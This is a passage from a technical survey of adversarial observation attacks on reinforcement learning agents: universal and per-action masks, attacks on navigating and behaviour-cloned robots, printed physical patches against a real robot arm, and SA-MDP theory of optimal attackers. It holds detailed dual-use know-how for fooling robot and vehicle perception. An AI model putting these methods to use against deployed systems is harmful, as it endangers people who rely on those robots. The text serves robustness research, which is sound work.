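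They also attacked PPO agents controlling the simulated robots Walker2d and Humanoid. Adding the mask took 0.029 milliseconds for Walker2d and 0.024 for Humanoid, while FGSM took 0.31 and 0.35. Both methods fit within the available time of about 7.9 milliseconds. These attacks needed a much larger budget, around ε = 0.2, to work well. FGSM did more damage on Humanoid, while the mask did more on Walker2d once ε reached 0.12.

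The loss function is one likely reason for the larger budget. Tekgul and Marchal searched for a mask that lowers PPO's value estimate V(s), and Zhang and colleagues had often gotten poor results from per-state attacks of this kind. Tekgul and Marchal suggest copying the policy network instead and searching for the mask that changes its output most.

Fixing the mask also requires a larger perturbation. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) compared the two approaches on four Atari games, changing only the newest frame. A per-state attack generally needed a budget of about 0.2 grey levels to reduce an agent to the level of random play. A constant mask, built from gradients averaged over an episode, needed about 1.5 grey levels (0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1), which is seven or eight times as much. Both perturbations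 are hard to see.

Constant masks under an l∞ limit failed in one of their tests, where the victim was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, playing Space Invaders. Masks under an l2 limit worked there at about one grey level. The sign step may be responsible. If a pixel's gradient points up in half the frames and down in the other half, the average is close to zero, but taking the sign still changes that pixel by the full amount. The l2 version barely changes it and mostly alters pixels whose gradients point the same way across frames.

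### One mask for each action

An attacker may want to control an agent rather than make it fail. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) prepares one mask for each action available to the victim. Adding the mask δₐ to the newest observation should make the victim take action a, whatever the observation shows. The attacker specifies the desired behaviour with a target policy. At each step, the attacker runs this policy on the true observations and adds the mask for the action it outputs.

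CopyCAT is therefore only partly state-independent. Each mask is fixed, but the attacker chooses among them according to the current state. Choosing a mask requires one pass through the target policy at every step, but no gradients.

To train the masks, Hussenot and colleagues recorded about 10,000 observations of the victim's normal play. For each action a, they state that they maximise

E[log π(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)) + α‖δₐ‖₂], with ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε,

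where f builds the agent's input from the newest observation oₜ and the earlier ones, and α sets the weight of the norm term. The log term rewards masks that make action a more likely.

The plus sign before α must be a mistake, because it would reward larger masks. Hussenot and colleagues describe α as a way to make the attack smaller and harder to detect, and they found that lowering α raised the success rate, which fits a penalty. The 2019 version of the work confirms that the sign should be minus. In that version, they minimised a KL divergence plus α‖δₐ‖₂². When the target is a single action, the divergence equals −log π(a | …), so minimising the sum is the same as maximising log π(a | …) − α‖δₐ‖₂². The error also appears in the open-archive copy of the conference paper.

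To test whether the attack controlled the victim or only disrupted it, the experiments used a DQN agent as the victim and a higher-scoring Rainbow agent as the target. If the victim followed the target policy, its score should rise to Rainbow's level. The games were Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with five victims and 80 episodes for each.

CopyCAT made the victim take the targeted action more than 99% of the time, and the victim's average return matched Rainbow's. A targeted version of FGSM, also limited to the newest frame, made the victim take the targeted action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders, and the victim's return never matched Rainbow's in any of the three games.

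In one setting, CopyCAT controlled 85% of the agent's actions, but the return still fell short of Rainbow's. If errors were independent, an agent that took the targeted action 85% of the time would do so ten times in a row in only about 20% of attempts, compared with about 90% if it took the targeted action 99% of the time.

The optimisation also produced fainter perturbations than FGSM. In Space Invaders, a mask that made the agent do nothing had an l2 size of 0.78 at ε = 0.03, whereas an FGSM perturbation would measure 2.52. The 2019 masks were far more visible. They had no fixed limit, and one changed some pixels by up to 75 of 255 grey levels, although most of the mask was close to zero.

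A black-box version trained 100 candidate masks per action on four substitute DQN agents, then queried the victim to find the best one. It worked less well than the white-box version, and Hussenot and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Masks for navigating agents

Xiao and colleagues, like Tekgul and Marchal, compute their masks from states the victim reaches when nobody is interfering, but applying a mask soon leads the victim to different states. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2023) addressed this mismatch for agents that navigate simulated buildings using a colour or depth camera.

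They start from the observation that a victim with a constant mask δ behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with a different policy, π(a | s + δ). The attacker can therefore adapt the policy gradient, a standard formula for training agents, to train the mask:

∇J(δ) = (1/(1 − γ)) E[Q_δ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s + δ)].

Here J(δ) is the victim's expected return under the mask, and Q_δ(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s if the mask stays in place. Unlike simple averaging, the formula averages over the states and actions that occur under the mask, and it weights each action according to the return that follows. Moving δ against this gradient makes actions that lead to high returns less likely.

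The Reward UAP attack estimates Q_δ from the rewards in each episode, or substitutes the victim's own Q function. Trajectory UAP uses only whether the agent reached its goal. Both attacks alternate between running the victim under the current perturbation and updating the perturbation. They are universal because the perturbation is fixed, and dynamics-aware because the attacker chooses it for its long-term effect.

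Ying and colleagues compared them with a plain mask that minimised the probability of the victim's preferred action on undisturbed episodes. Each attack computed its mask from only five episodes. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached its goal. Gibson, MP3D and Habitat-test are sets of indoor scenes.

| Scenes and camera | No attack | Plain mask | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
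|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson, depth | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| MP3D, depth | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Habitat-test, depth | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gibson, colour | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MP3D, colour | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Habitat-test, colour | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Accounting for the dynamics made a large difference with the depth camera in Gibson. Elsewhere the plain mask usually did almost as well, and in MP3D with the colour camera it did slightly better. More data helped Reward UAP in particular. With 15 episodes instead of five, it reduced the agent's success on Habitat-test with the depth camera to 0.16, while success stayed at 0.49 under the plain mask and was 0.47 under Trajectory UAP.

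Trajectory UAP may have gained less because it learns only from successful episodes. When the agent misses its goal, the estimated return is zero, so the episode contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Masks for robots that learn from demonstrations

In behaviour cloning, a robot learns to copy recorded human demonstrations without any reward. The resulting policy still turns camera images into actions, so the same kind of attack applies. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five types of cloned policy on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can between bins (Can) and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square).

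The attacker needs only the demonstrations and the network. In each round, the attacker adds the current mask to all the recorded images and sums the gradients of the policy's training loss. The attacker then changes the mask by a small step, using the sign of the summed gradients, to raise that loss. Because the demonstrations supply correct actions, the attacker doesn't have to assume that the policy's preferred action is right. The perturbation budget was 16/256, or 0.0625. Tekgul and Marchal's masks defeated most of their Atari agents with a budget of 0.01, less than a sixth of that.

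The policies choose actions differently. Vanilla BC outputs an action directly. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier observations and can represent several alternative actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many sampled actions and picks the one with the best score. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. VQ-BeT uses a transformer to predict codes that stand for short sequences of movement. The table gives success rates before and after the attack, each from 150 trials.

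| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Kalra and colleagues conclude that IBC and Diffusion Policy are more robust than policies that output actions directly, and suggest that sampling during action selection helps. Only the results on the Lift task support this. On the other two tasks, IBC hardly succeeded even without an attack, and Diffusion Policy failed almost completely under attack. Even on Lift, the results for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT varied widely between the three random seeds.

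Masks computed on one type of policy often worked against other types too, especially masks computed on Diffusion Policy. On Can, such a mask reduced Vanilla BC to 0.01 and VQ-BeT to 0.50, compared with 0.72 and 0.93 under random noise of the same maximum size. On Square, the figures were 0.04 and 0.22, compared with 0.64 and 0.68. Transfer to Diffusion Policy was weaker, and a mask computed on Vanilla BC left it at 0.93 on Square.

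Masks transferred little on Lift, where the success rates of four of the five policies barely fell under masks made for a different type of policy. The largest reduction Kalra and colleagues report, 88%, was for the fifth policy, LSTM-GMM, whose success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.41 under random noise alone. All five used the same kind of image-processing network, ResNet-18, which may have made transfer easier on Can and Square.

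### Why a fixed mask can work

Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between frames within an episode. Tekgul and Marchal tested this explanation by attacking an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of unrelated photographs. OSFW(U), which averages gradients, changed the classifier's label for up to 30% of images, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reached 78% with the algorithm behind UAP-S. Tekgul and Marchal concluded that OSFW(U) relies on similarity between frames and UAP-S does not.

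However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. OSFW(U) takes a single step, while the other algorithm refines its mask over many passes, so better optimisation may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would run both methods on the same frames, first from a single episode and then from many unrelated episodes.

Hussenot and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a mask can work on images that aren't similar to one another. They used CopyCAT's method to train a mask on just 80 ImageNet photographs so that a classifier would label everything "tiger shark". With the mask added, the classifier gave that label to 88% of the 920 photographs held back for testing. Similar frames may still make a good mask easier to find.

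They hypothesize that a mask moves all observations together into a region where the network chooses one particular action. A linear network shows how this could happen. Let g(x) = w·x be the score of "up" minus the score of "down" in Pong. A mask δ changes g by the same amount, w·δ, in every state. If the mask lowers g by more than its largest unperturbed value, the agent will always choose "down".

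In a linear network, a universal mask that turns "up" into "down" cannot also turn "down" into "up", because it pushes every state in the same direction. It therefore imposes a single action. This could still be disastrous in Pong, where a paddle that only moves down soon misses the ball, but it would do little harm in a task where the imposed action is usually correct.

Deep networks are nonlinear, so a mask's effect can vary from state to state. CopyCAT's success shows that masks which impose a single action exist for trained Atari agents. UAP-S and averaged-gradient masks may work differently, since their objective is only to change the action.

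It is also unclear whether a mask exploits something about the task or a quirk of one network's weights. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) identifies stolen copies of an agent by searching for masks that mislead the original network but not others trained independently on the same game. In two Atari games, stolen copies took the same actions as the original under these masks, while independently trained agents did not match it closely enough to be mistaken for copies. Some weaknesses are therefore specific to one set of weights. Because Tekgul and Asokan selected masks for this property, their result is weak evidence of how well ordinary masks transfer.

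Kalra and colleagues come closer to answering that in their robot experiments, where they also tried masks on independently trained policies of the same type. On Lift, Vanilla BC succeeded in 7% of trials under a mask computed from its own weights, but in 77% under a mask computed from another Vanilla BC policy. For Diffusion Policy, the figures were 47% and 97%. Most of the damage on Lift therefore depended on the particular weights. On Can, masks from another policy of the same type reduced the success rate to 2% for Vanilla BC and 0% for Diffusion Policy, almost as low as with masks computed from their own weights. This may be because Can requires more precise movements than Lift, so even a mask that fits the network poorly makes the robot fail.

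## Are per-state and universal attacks realistic?

Most attacks on observations assume that the attacker has substantial access to the victim. Depending on the method, the attacker may have to rewrite frames in the agent's memory, see the current observation and finish a computation before the agent acts, control every pixel or sensor value, or know the network's weights. Few attacks require all of this, and some of these demands are much harder to meet than others.

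### Write access to memory

The attack of Huang and colleagues changes all four frames in the stack, including those already in the agent's memory. Hussenot and colleagues object that this amounts to write access to the agent's inner workings, which they consider too strong an assumption. They place the attacker between the agent and its environment, with read-only access to the agent. This attacker can copy the weights and architecture but can change only the newest observation.

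CopyCAT meets this condition, and so does FGSM if the attacker takes the gradient with respect to only the newest frame. The objection therefore applies to only one way of carrying out per-state attacks.

An altered frame stays in the stack for several steps, so later inputs contain old masks as well as the new one. Hussenot and colleagues trained their white-box masks on stacks whose older frames were clean, and the masks still worked during play. For the black-box version, they tested each candidate mask on stacks whose three older frames carried other masks, which is closer to what happens in a game.

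Tekgul and Marchal also rule out write access, but for another reason. They argue that an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory doesn't need adversarial perturbations, because it can ruin the agent's performance by filling the memory with arbitrary data. The argument is convincing if the attacker only wants to do damage, but less so if it also wants to go unnoticed.

UAP-S, one of their own attacks, may not satisfy the condition for every agent, because it uses a different mask for each position in the stack. In a standard DQN, the stack slides forward one frame at a time, so a frame that arrives with the "newest" mask later moves to an older position that requires a different mask, and the attacker would have to rewrite the frame. This problem doesn't arise if every decision uses four fresh frames, or with UAP-O, which uses the same mask in every position.

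### Time to compute

Tekgul and Marchal define the time available to a per-state attacker as the interval between frames minus the time the agent takes to choose and execute an action. An attacker who needs longer has to pause the environment, which is easy in an emulator but impossible when the agent is driving a real car.

It is less clear which attacks this excludes. Hussenot and colleagues write in one place that computing gradients at every step is not feasible in real time, but elsewhere they accept FGSM as a real-time baseline. Tekgul and Marchal's measurements suggest that FGSM is fast enough, since it used only about a ninth of the time available in Atari. However, they ran it on a workstation with a dedicated graphics card, and malicious code on a robot's onboard computer would probably have much less computing power.

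Tekgul and Marchal also argue that iterative attacks have to query the agent many times and reset the environment. This objection is fair when the attacker lacks the weights, but an attacker who has copied the network can run PGD on the copy while the game continues, as long as their computer is fast enough.

A fixed mask avoids the deadline, and the attacker doesn't even need to see the current observation, except in CopyCAT.

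### Reaching the pixels and the weights

Xiao and colleagues sort twelve attacks by whether they run in real time, whether an attacker could apply them physically, and whether they depend on earlier frames. They call an attack "independent" if it computes each frame's perturbation separately and "sequential" if it uses some frames to build a perturbation for later ones. Their table merges methods that differ only in how they estimate gradients.

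| Attack | Needs weights | Real time | Physical | Temporal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | Yes | No | Independent |
| Carlini–Wagner optimisation | Yes | Too slow | No | Independent |
| Network trained to output perturbations | Yes | Yes | No | Independent |
| FGSM on a surrogate | No | Yes | No | Independent |
| Finite differences | No | Too slow | No | Independent |
| Mask from early frames, exact gradients | Yes | Yes | No | Sequential |
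| Mask from early frames, estimated gradients | No | Yes | No | Sequential |
| Network trained to alter actions | Yes | Yes | No | Independent |
| Search over environment dynamics | No | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |

Only the attack on the dynamics counts as physical. The last column describes how the attacker computes a perturbation, so a "sequential" attack does not necessarily produce a believable sequence of images.

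Gleave (2020) argues in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that attackers rarely have direct access to a victim's observations. Other drivers can influence what an autonomous car's camera records, but they can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Gleave's attackers are opponents in the same environment who mislead the victim through their movements.

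An outside attacker could more plausibly tamper with some sensors than with cameras. *ASGARD* (2026), which is about protecting drones, gives GPS spoofing as an example of a physical attack on the measurements a policy receives. But a GPS spoofer controls little besides the position reading, whereas norm-bounded attacks usually alter every value. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also criticise white-box attacks for perturbing all dimensions indiscriminately, but because they think this makes the attacks weaker.

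The assumption that the attacker knows the agent's weights is easier to defend. Kalra and colleagues point out that developers increasingly publish the weights of trained models, which others then deploy without retraining. When the weights are secret, the attacker can often use a surrogate model instead.

The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* requires 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and practice in a matching environment, but no access to the victim's weights and no queries to it. The recordings can come from another policy. Across 11 pairs of independently trained policies, the attack did a median of 1.03 times as much damage with another policy's recordings as with the victim's own. However, the attacker still needs 25 gradient steps to alter each observation.

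### Changes smaller than one grey level

The perturbations of Huang and colleagues at ε = 0.001 disappear when the software saves the image in 8 bits. If a pixel has grey level k, the network receives k/255, and adding 0.001 changes the level to

255 × (k/255 + 0.001) = k + 0.255,

which rounds back to k. Any change below half a level, about 0.002, disappears in the same way.

One exception is that some software truncates instead of rounding, so k − 0.255 becomes k − 1. A change of −0.001 then grows to a full grey level, while +0.001 still vanishes. An attacker can also produce fractional changes by altering the original colour image, if the software keeps decimals when it converts colour to grey. Blue usually contributes about 11% of the brightness, so one level of blue shifts the grey value by roughly 0.0004.

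Most masks are large enough to survive rounding to 8-bit values. UAP-S halved returns at a budget of about one grey level, CopyCAT's masks at ε = 0.03 can change a pixel by almost eight levels, and the masks of Kalra and colleagues can change one by 16. Rounding would erase the per-state perturbations of about 0.2 grey levels that defeated Atari agents in Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin's 2019 experiments. Fixed masks need to be larger than per-state perturbations, which is a disadvantage when comparing budgets but matters much less when the perturbation has to pass through an 8-bit image.

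### Sequences that could not occur

Limiting the perturbation to each frame does not ensure that consecutive frames are consistent with each other, which matters for an agent but not for a classifier of unrelated photographs.

An attacker might be allowed to shift a walking robot's measured tilt by up to 3° in either direction. The attacker could then make the reading 3° too low at one step and 3° too high at the next without exceeding the limit. But if the steps are 0.02 seconds apart, the false readings imply an extra rotation of 300° per second, which would conflict with the robot's other sensor readings.

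Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, met this problem when attacking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, tended to swing between the extremes of its range. Real estimation errors are smoother, so the researchers penalised abrupt changes in the attacker's output and capped the change per step at a tenth of the maximum perturbation. With a 3° limit, the false tilt can change by at most 0.3° per step and takes at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

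Similarly, on images, FGSM chooses the sign of each pixel's change afresh at every step, so a pixel's perturbation can jump by 2ε between frames and a still background may flicker. A constant mask doesn't flicker, but it adds a pattern that the game would never draw. CopyCAT's pattern changes whenever the attacker targets a different action.

Such inconsistencies harm the attacker only if a person or program checks for them. Tekgul and Marchal found that attacks also disrupt the usual order of an agent's actions, and built a detector based on this. Illusory attacks and attacks that use image-generating diffusion models are designed to make the false observations more believable.

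### Tests on physical robots

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* includes a test on a small driving robot. The robot compresses each camera image into 128 numbers and adds its measured speed and rate of turn. An attack that could change each number by up to 0.1 drove the robot off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs of up to 300 steps. The robot stayed on the track in all five runs with random perturbations of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without an attack.

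This shows that a bounded attack computed without the victim's weights can work on a real vehicle, with real sensor noise and delays, but not that an outsider could carry it out. The attacker altered the compressed numbers inside the perception software, and there may be no camera image that would produce the same values. A workstation also ran both the policy and the attack, which makes the time limit easier to meet.

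*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the software while it is carried out. The victim is a PPO-trained policy that uses a wrist-mounted camera to guide a robot's gripper to a target. The attacker optimises the surface pattern of an ordinary-shaped object in simulation, averaging over many distances and viewing angles, then prints the pattern and leaves the object near the target. The pattern stays fixed while the robot moves, much like a universal mask, but it is plainly visible and has no norm bound.

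They tested a cube and a cylinder in two settings with a real Fetch robot, running 30 trials for each combination. The robot failed to reach its target in 60% to 77% of trials, compared with 81% to 85% in simulation. In 50% to 73% of the real trials, it went to the attacker's object instead. This is stronger evidence that the attack worked than the failure rate, because ordinary errors would be unlikely to bring the gripper to that object so often.

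The attacker used the policy's weights to design the pattern, but patterns also transferred to three other network architectures in simulation. A pattern optimised only to push the robot's actions away from normal caused failure in just 15% of simulated trials, because the robot recovered once the object left the camera's view. A pattern that drew the gripper towards the object caused failure in 82%.

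*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that also follow written instructions, using physical patches meant to work across tasks and models.

An attack can fool a driving network without making the vehicle misbehave. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used adversarial patches to attack three complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Patches that made a vehicle stop often worked across systems. Steering attacks were harder because they also had to get past the controller that turns a planned path into steering commands. In two of the systems, they also had to get past a rule that follows the GPS route when the network's path strays too far from it. Experiments that attack a policy network alone may therefore overstate the danger to a vehicle with such safeguards.

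### The case for norm-bounded attacks

Masks and surrogates each remove some of the assumptions that make norm-bounded attacks unrealistic, but attackers who use them still alter pixels or sensor values inside the system. Lee and colleagues remove that requirement by giving up the norm bound, and their false object also appears in a sequence of genuine camera images.

The bound can also be too strict. Researchers often justify it by saying that a person might notice larger perturbations, but Wong and colleagues allow conspicuous patches because nobody supervises the vehicle.

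Another justification for these attacks doesn't assume a malicious attacker. Duan and colleagues present attacks as a way to evaluate robustness, because real observations are often inaccurate. Shi and colleagues chose their perturbation limit on this basis, using motion-capture measurements that showed ANYmal's estimate of its orientation could be wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. Their attack combined false readings with hostile movement commands. It destabilised the real robot when the readings could be off by up to 3°, but failed when the limit was 2° or less. False readings alone did not bring the robot down even in simulation, so the test is not evidence that sensor error of this size would topple it in normal use.

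Attacks can still find failures that ordinary testing misses. Shi and colleagues ran four standard tests on a simpler walking controller in simulation, pushing the robot with random or constant forces of up to 100 newtons. None of the tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but a trained attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

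These were pushes, not false observations, but the same reasoning applies to both. The attack proves that a dangerous sequence exists within the limits, but doesn't measure how often one would arise by chance. The random tests suggest that this is rare. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the failure rate is at most about 0.3% per trial at 95% confidence, though even that could be too high for a robot that walks all day.

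## Why can attacking each state on its own fall short of the worst case?

A per-state attack targets each decision separately. It can therefore miss a more damaging sequence, in which the victim first makes a mistake that does little harm itself but leads to a state where the next perturbation does far more.

Suppose a simulated car has three actions at the start of a two-step episode. "Track" keeps it in its lane, gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B. "Brake" gives 0 and also leads to B. "Drift" gives 0.9 and leads to state C. In B, the car receives a reward of 10 under any allowed perturbation. In C, it receives 10 if the attacker leaves its observation unchanged and 0 if the attacker perturbs it. Rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can make the car take any of the three actions at the start.

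| First action | Immediate reward | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Brake | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Drift | 0.9 | 10.9 | 0.9 |

Without an attack, the car tracks and earns 11. An attacker who minimises the immediate reward makes it brake, which leaves it with 10. An attacker who picks the action with the lowest of the victim's ordinary Q-values does the same, because those values are 11 for tracking, 10 for braking and 10.9 for drifting. The optimal attacker makes the car drift, then perturbs it again in C, which leaves it with 0.9.

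A more accurate critic would not help the attacker here, because 10.9 is exactly what drifting is worth if the attack then stops.

Greedy attacks are optimal whenever the action that would be worst if the attacker stopped interfering is also the worst if the attacker continues. In Pong, for example, a missed ball loses the agent a point in both cases, and the PGD attack of Zhang and colleagues reached the lowest possible score without planning.

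### The attacker's own decision problem

The SA-MDP defines "optimal attacker" precisely. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) for each true state s, which contains the states that the attacker may show the victim instead, such as all those within ε of s. The attacker is a function ν that picks a state from B(s). The victim draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s.

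For a fixed victim, the lowest value that an attacker can achieve satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, because the attacker changes only what the victim observes. V(s′) is the value of the next state if the attack continues. Replacing it with the victim's ordinary value function gives the greedy attack on Q-values, and deleting it gives the attack on immediate reward.

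This has the same form as the equation for an agent choosing its best action, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent, with the attacker as an agent in a Markov decision process that has the same states. Its action is the choice of ŝ, its reward is the negative of the victim's, and the probability of moving from s to s′ is Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a). In the proof, observations outside B(s) carry a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never chooses them.

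Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had reached the same formulation a year earlier. They also show which Q-values the attacker needs. For a deterministic victim, the worth to the attacker of showing ŝ in state s is

−Q(s, π(ŝ)),

where Q belongs to the victim under attack, not to the undisturbed victim. In the car example these values are 11, 10 and 0.9, the last column of the table. They describe the older gradient attacks, which rely on the undisturbed policy or its Q-values, as a first-order approximation of an optimal attack.

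The equivalence means that standard results about Markov decision processes apply to the attacker. An optimal attack exists, it can be deterministic, and a single ν is optimal from every starting state.

The attacker can compute the worst-case value of each state by guessing a value for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating with the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure is a contraction: each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. For two sets of guesses and the same ŝ, subtracting one right-hand side from the other cancels the rewards and leaves γ times an average of the differences between the guesses. Taking the minimum over ŝ cannot increase the largest difference. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 459 sweeps.

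The car example needs only two sweeps, since its episodes last two steps. If all guesses start at zero, the first sweep gives B a value of 10 and C a value of 0. It also gives the start a value of 0, because braking has the lowest immediate reward. In the second sweep, the options at the start are worth 11, 10 and 0.9, and the attacker switches from braking to drifting because 0.9 is the lowest.

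McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the construction to attackers who can also change the true state, the action or the reward. They split each time step into four parts, one for each kind of tampering, and let the attacker's state record what has already happened within the step. The attacker's discount factor becomes γ^(1/4), so that a full time step is still discounted by γ. The attacker can also have a goal other than minimising the victim's return. For example, it can receive a reward of 1 each time the victim's action matches a target policy, which is the goal of CopyCAT.

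They conclude that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the victim's policy. This is practical only when the environment is small enough to write down as a table. Pong has far too many possible inputs to list, and just as many possible false observations. In such environments, attackers have to approximate the optimal attack, usually by training a network to act as the adversary.

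### Why the victim may have no best policy

The attacker has one strategy that is best from every state. The victim may not, and Zhang and colleagues show this with an environment of three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. Moving pays 1 in S₁ and staying pays 1 in S₂ and S₃, while the other choices pay nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 100. The attacker may show any state in place of any other. (The transition probabilities printed in the paper's appendix don't quite match its rewards. This version reproduces the values it reports.)

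Without an attacker, the best policy moves in S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃, which gives it a value of 100 in every state. The attacker reduces this value to 0 in every state by showing the agent S₂ when it is in S₁, so it stays, and S₁ when it is in S₂ or S₃, so it moves.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
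| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The attacker cannot influence an agent that chooses its action by tossing a coin, whatever state it sees. Of the eight deterministic policies, six respond differently to different states, and the attacker can reduce the value of all six to 0. The other two, "always stay" and "always move", each do worse than the coin toss from at least one state. So no deterministic policy matches or beats the coin toss from every state, whereas in an ordinary Markov decision process there is always a deterministic policy that matches or beats a given random one.

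Allowing random policies does not guarantee a best one either. In this example, no stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the state it is shown, is best from all three states. A best policy would have to match "always stay", which is worth 100 from S₂ and S₃, so it must always stay when shown either of those states. It must also always stay when shown S₁, because otherwise the attacker will show it S₁ in the other two states and bring their values below 100. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from S₁, where the coin is worth 50.

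The coin is not a particularly good compromise. An agent that moves with probability 0.1 regardless of what it sees does better, earning about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states, but it still earns over a third less than "always stay" from S₂ and S₃.

This non-existence result applies only when a policy must be best from every state. If the episode always starts in the same state, or in a known mixture of states, each policy has a single worst-case score, and a finite problem like this one has a highest-scoring stationary policy. Finding that policy may still be hard. McMahan and colleagues prove that when the attacker can alter observations, the victim's problem is NP-hard even to solve approximately, and no known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. Attacking a fixed victim is computationally much easier than choosing a victim that resists every attack.

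### How much an attacker can take

The theorem that Zhang and colleagues used to justify the maximal action difference attack limits the loss of value from any state to at most

α × max D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max |R|,

where the maximum runs over all states s and all allowed false states ŝ. D is the total variation distance, the largest amount of probability that shifts from some actions to others.

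A victim under a fixed attack behaves like an undisturbed agent with the policy π(a | ν(s)), so the proof can use an inequality that Achiam and colleagues had proved for any two policies. The factor (1 − γ)² makes α large because a changed action affects both the rewards and the states the agent later visits.

The bound is exact for the coin-tossing agent. Its action probabilities never change, so D is zero and the attacker cannot reduce its return. In other cases the bound is very loose. When rewards are never negative and γ is 0.99, it is smaller than the largest possible return only if no allowed perturbation shifts more than about 0.5% of the action probability.

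For a DQN, D is either 0 or 1, since its top-ranked action either changes or stays the same. The bound guarantees safety if the top action stays the same in every state, and is uninformative otherwise. Defences that train a policy to keep D small rely on the bound being informative when D is near 0.

In the car example, switching from tracking to braking and switching from tracking to drifting both have D = 1, so the maximal action difference attack would not favor drifting over braking.

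An agent's return under any particular attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on Humanoid that normally averaged 5,271. An attack based on the agent's own value estimates apparently did no harm, leaving an average of 5,495, but a combination of their two attacks reduced it to 884. The first result reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the agent, and the true minimum may be well below 884.

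### What a memoryless attacker leaves out

The SA-MDP theorems assume that the attacker chooses each perturbation from the current state alone, using a fixed, deterministic rule. This restriction doesn't weaken the attacker against a fixed victim that also has no memory, because the attacker's problem is then a Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy of this kind. The restriction matters when earlier steps limit what the attacker can do now or affect how the victim will respond.

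A limit on the number of attacks is one such case. If the attacker may perturb only one of the car's observations, making the car drift leaves 10.9, because no perturbation remains for C. Making it brake is then the best choice, although drifting is best when two perturbations are allowed. In a longer episode, the attacker may need to act differently in the same state depending on how many perturbations are left.

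The limit that Shi and colleagues placed on ANYmal's false tilt also links the attacker's choices across time steps, since the readings the attacker may send depend on the previous one. A frame stack links them too when the attacker can change only the newest frame, because the effect of a new perturbation depends on the earlier ones still in the stack.

The attacker can restore the Markov property by adding this information to the state: the number of perturbations left, the last false reading, or the altered frames still in the stack. The theory then applies again, but the attacker has a larger problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues left the formal analysis of attackers with memory to later work.

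Memory can help the victim too. Moves in the ring of three states are deterministic, so an agent that knows where it started and remembers its actions can work out where it is, ignore the false observations and earn 100. Russo and Proutiere note more generally that an attack leaves the victim with only partial information about the true state, and memoryless deterministic policies are known to be inadequate in that situation. The non-existence result therefore covers only victims that respond to each observation in isolation.

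### Choosing when to strike

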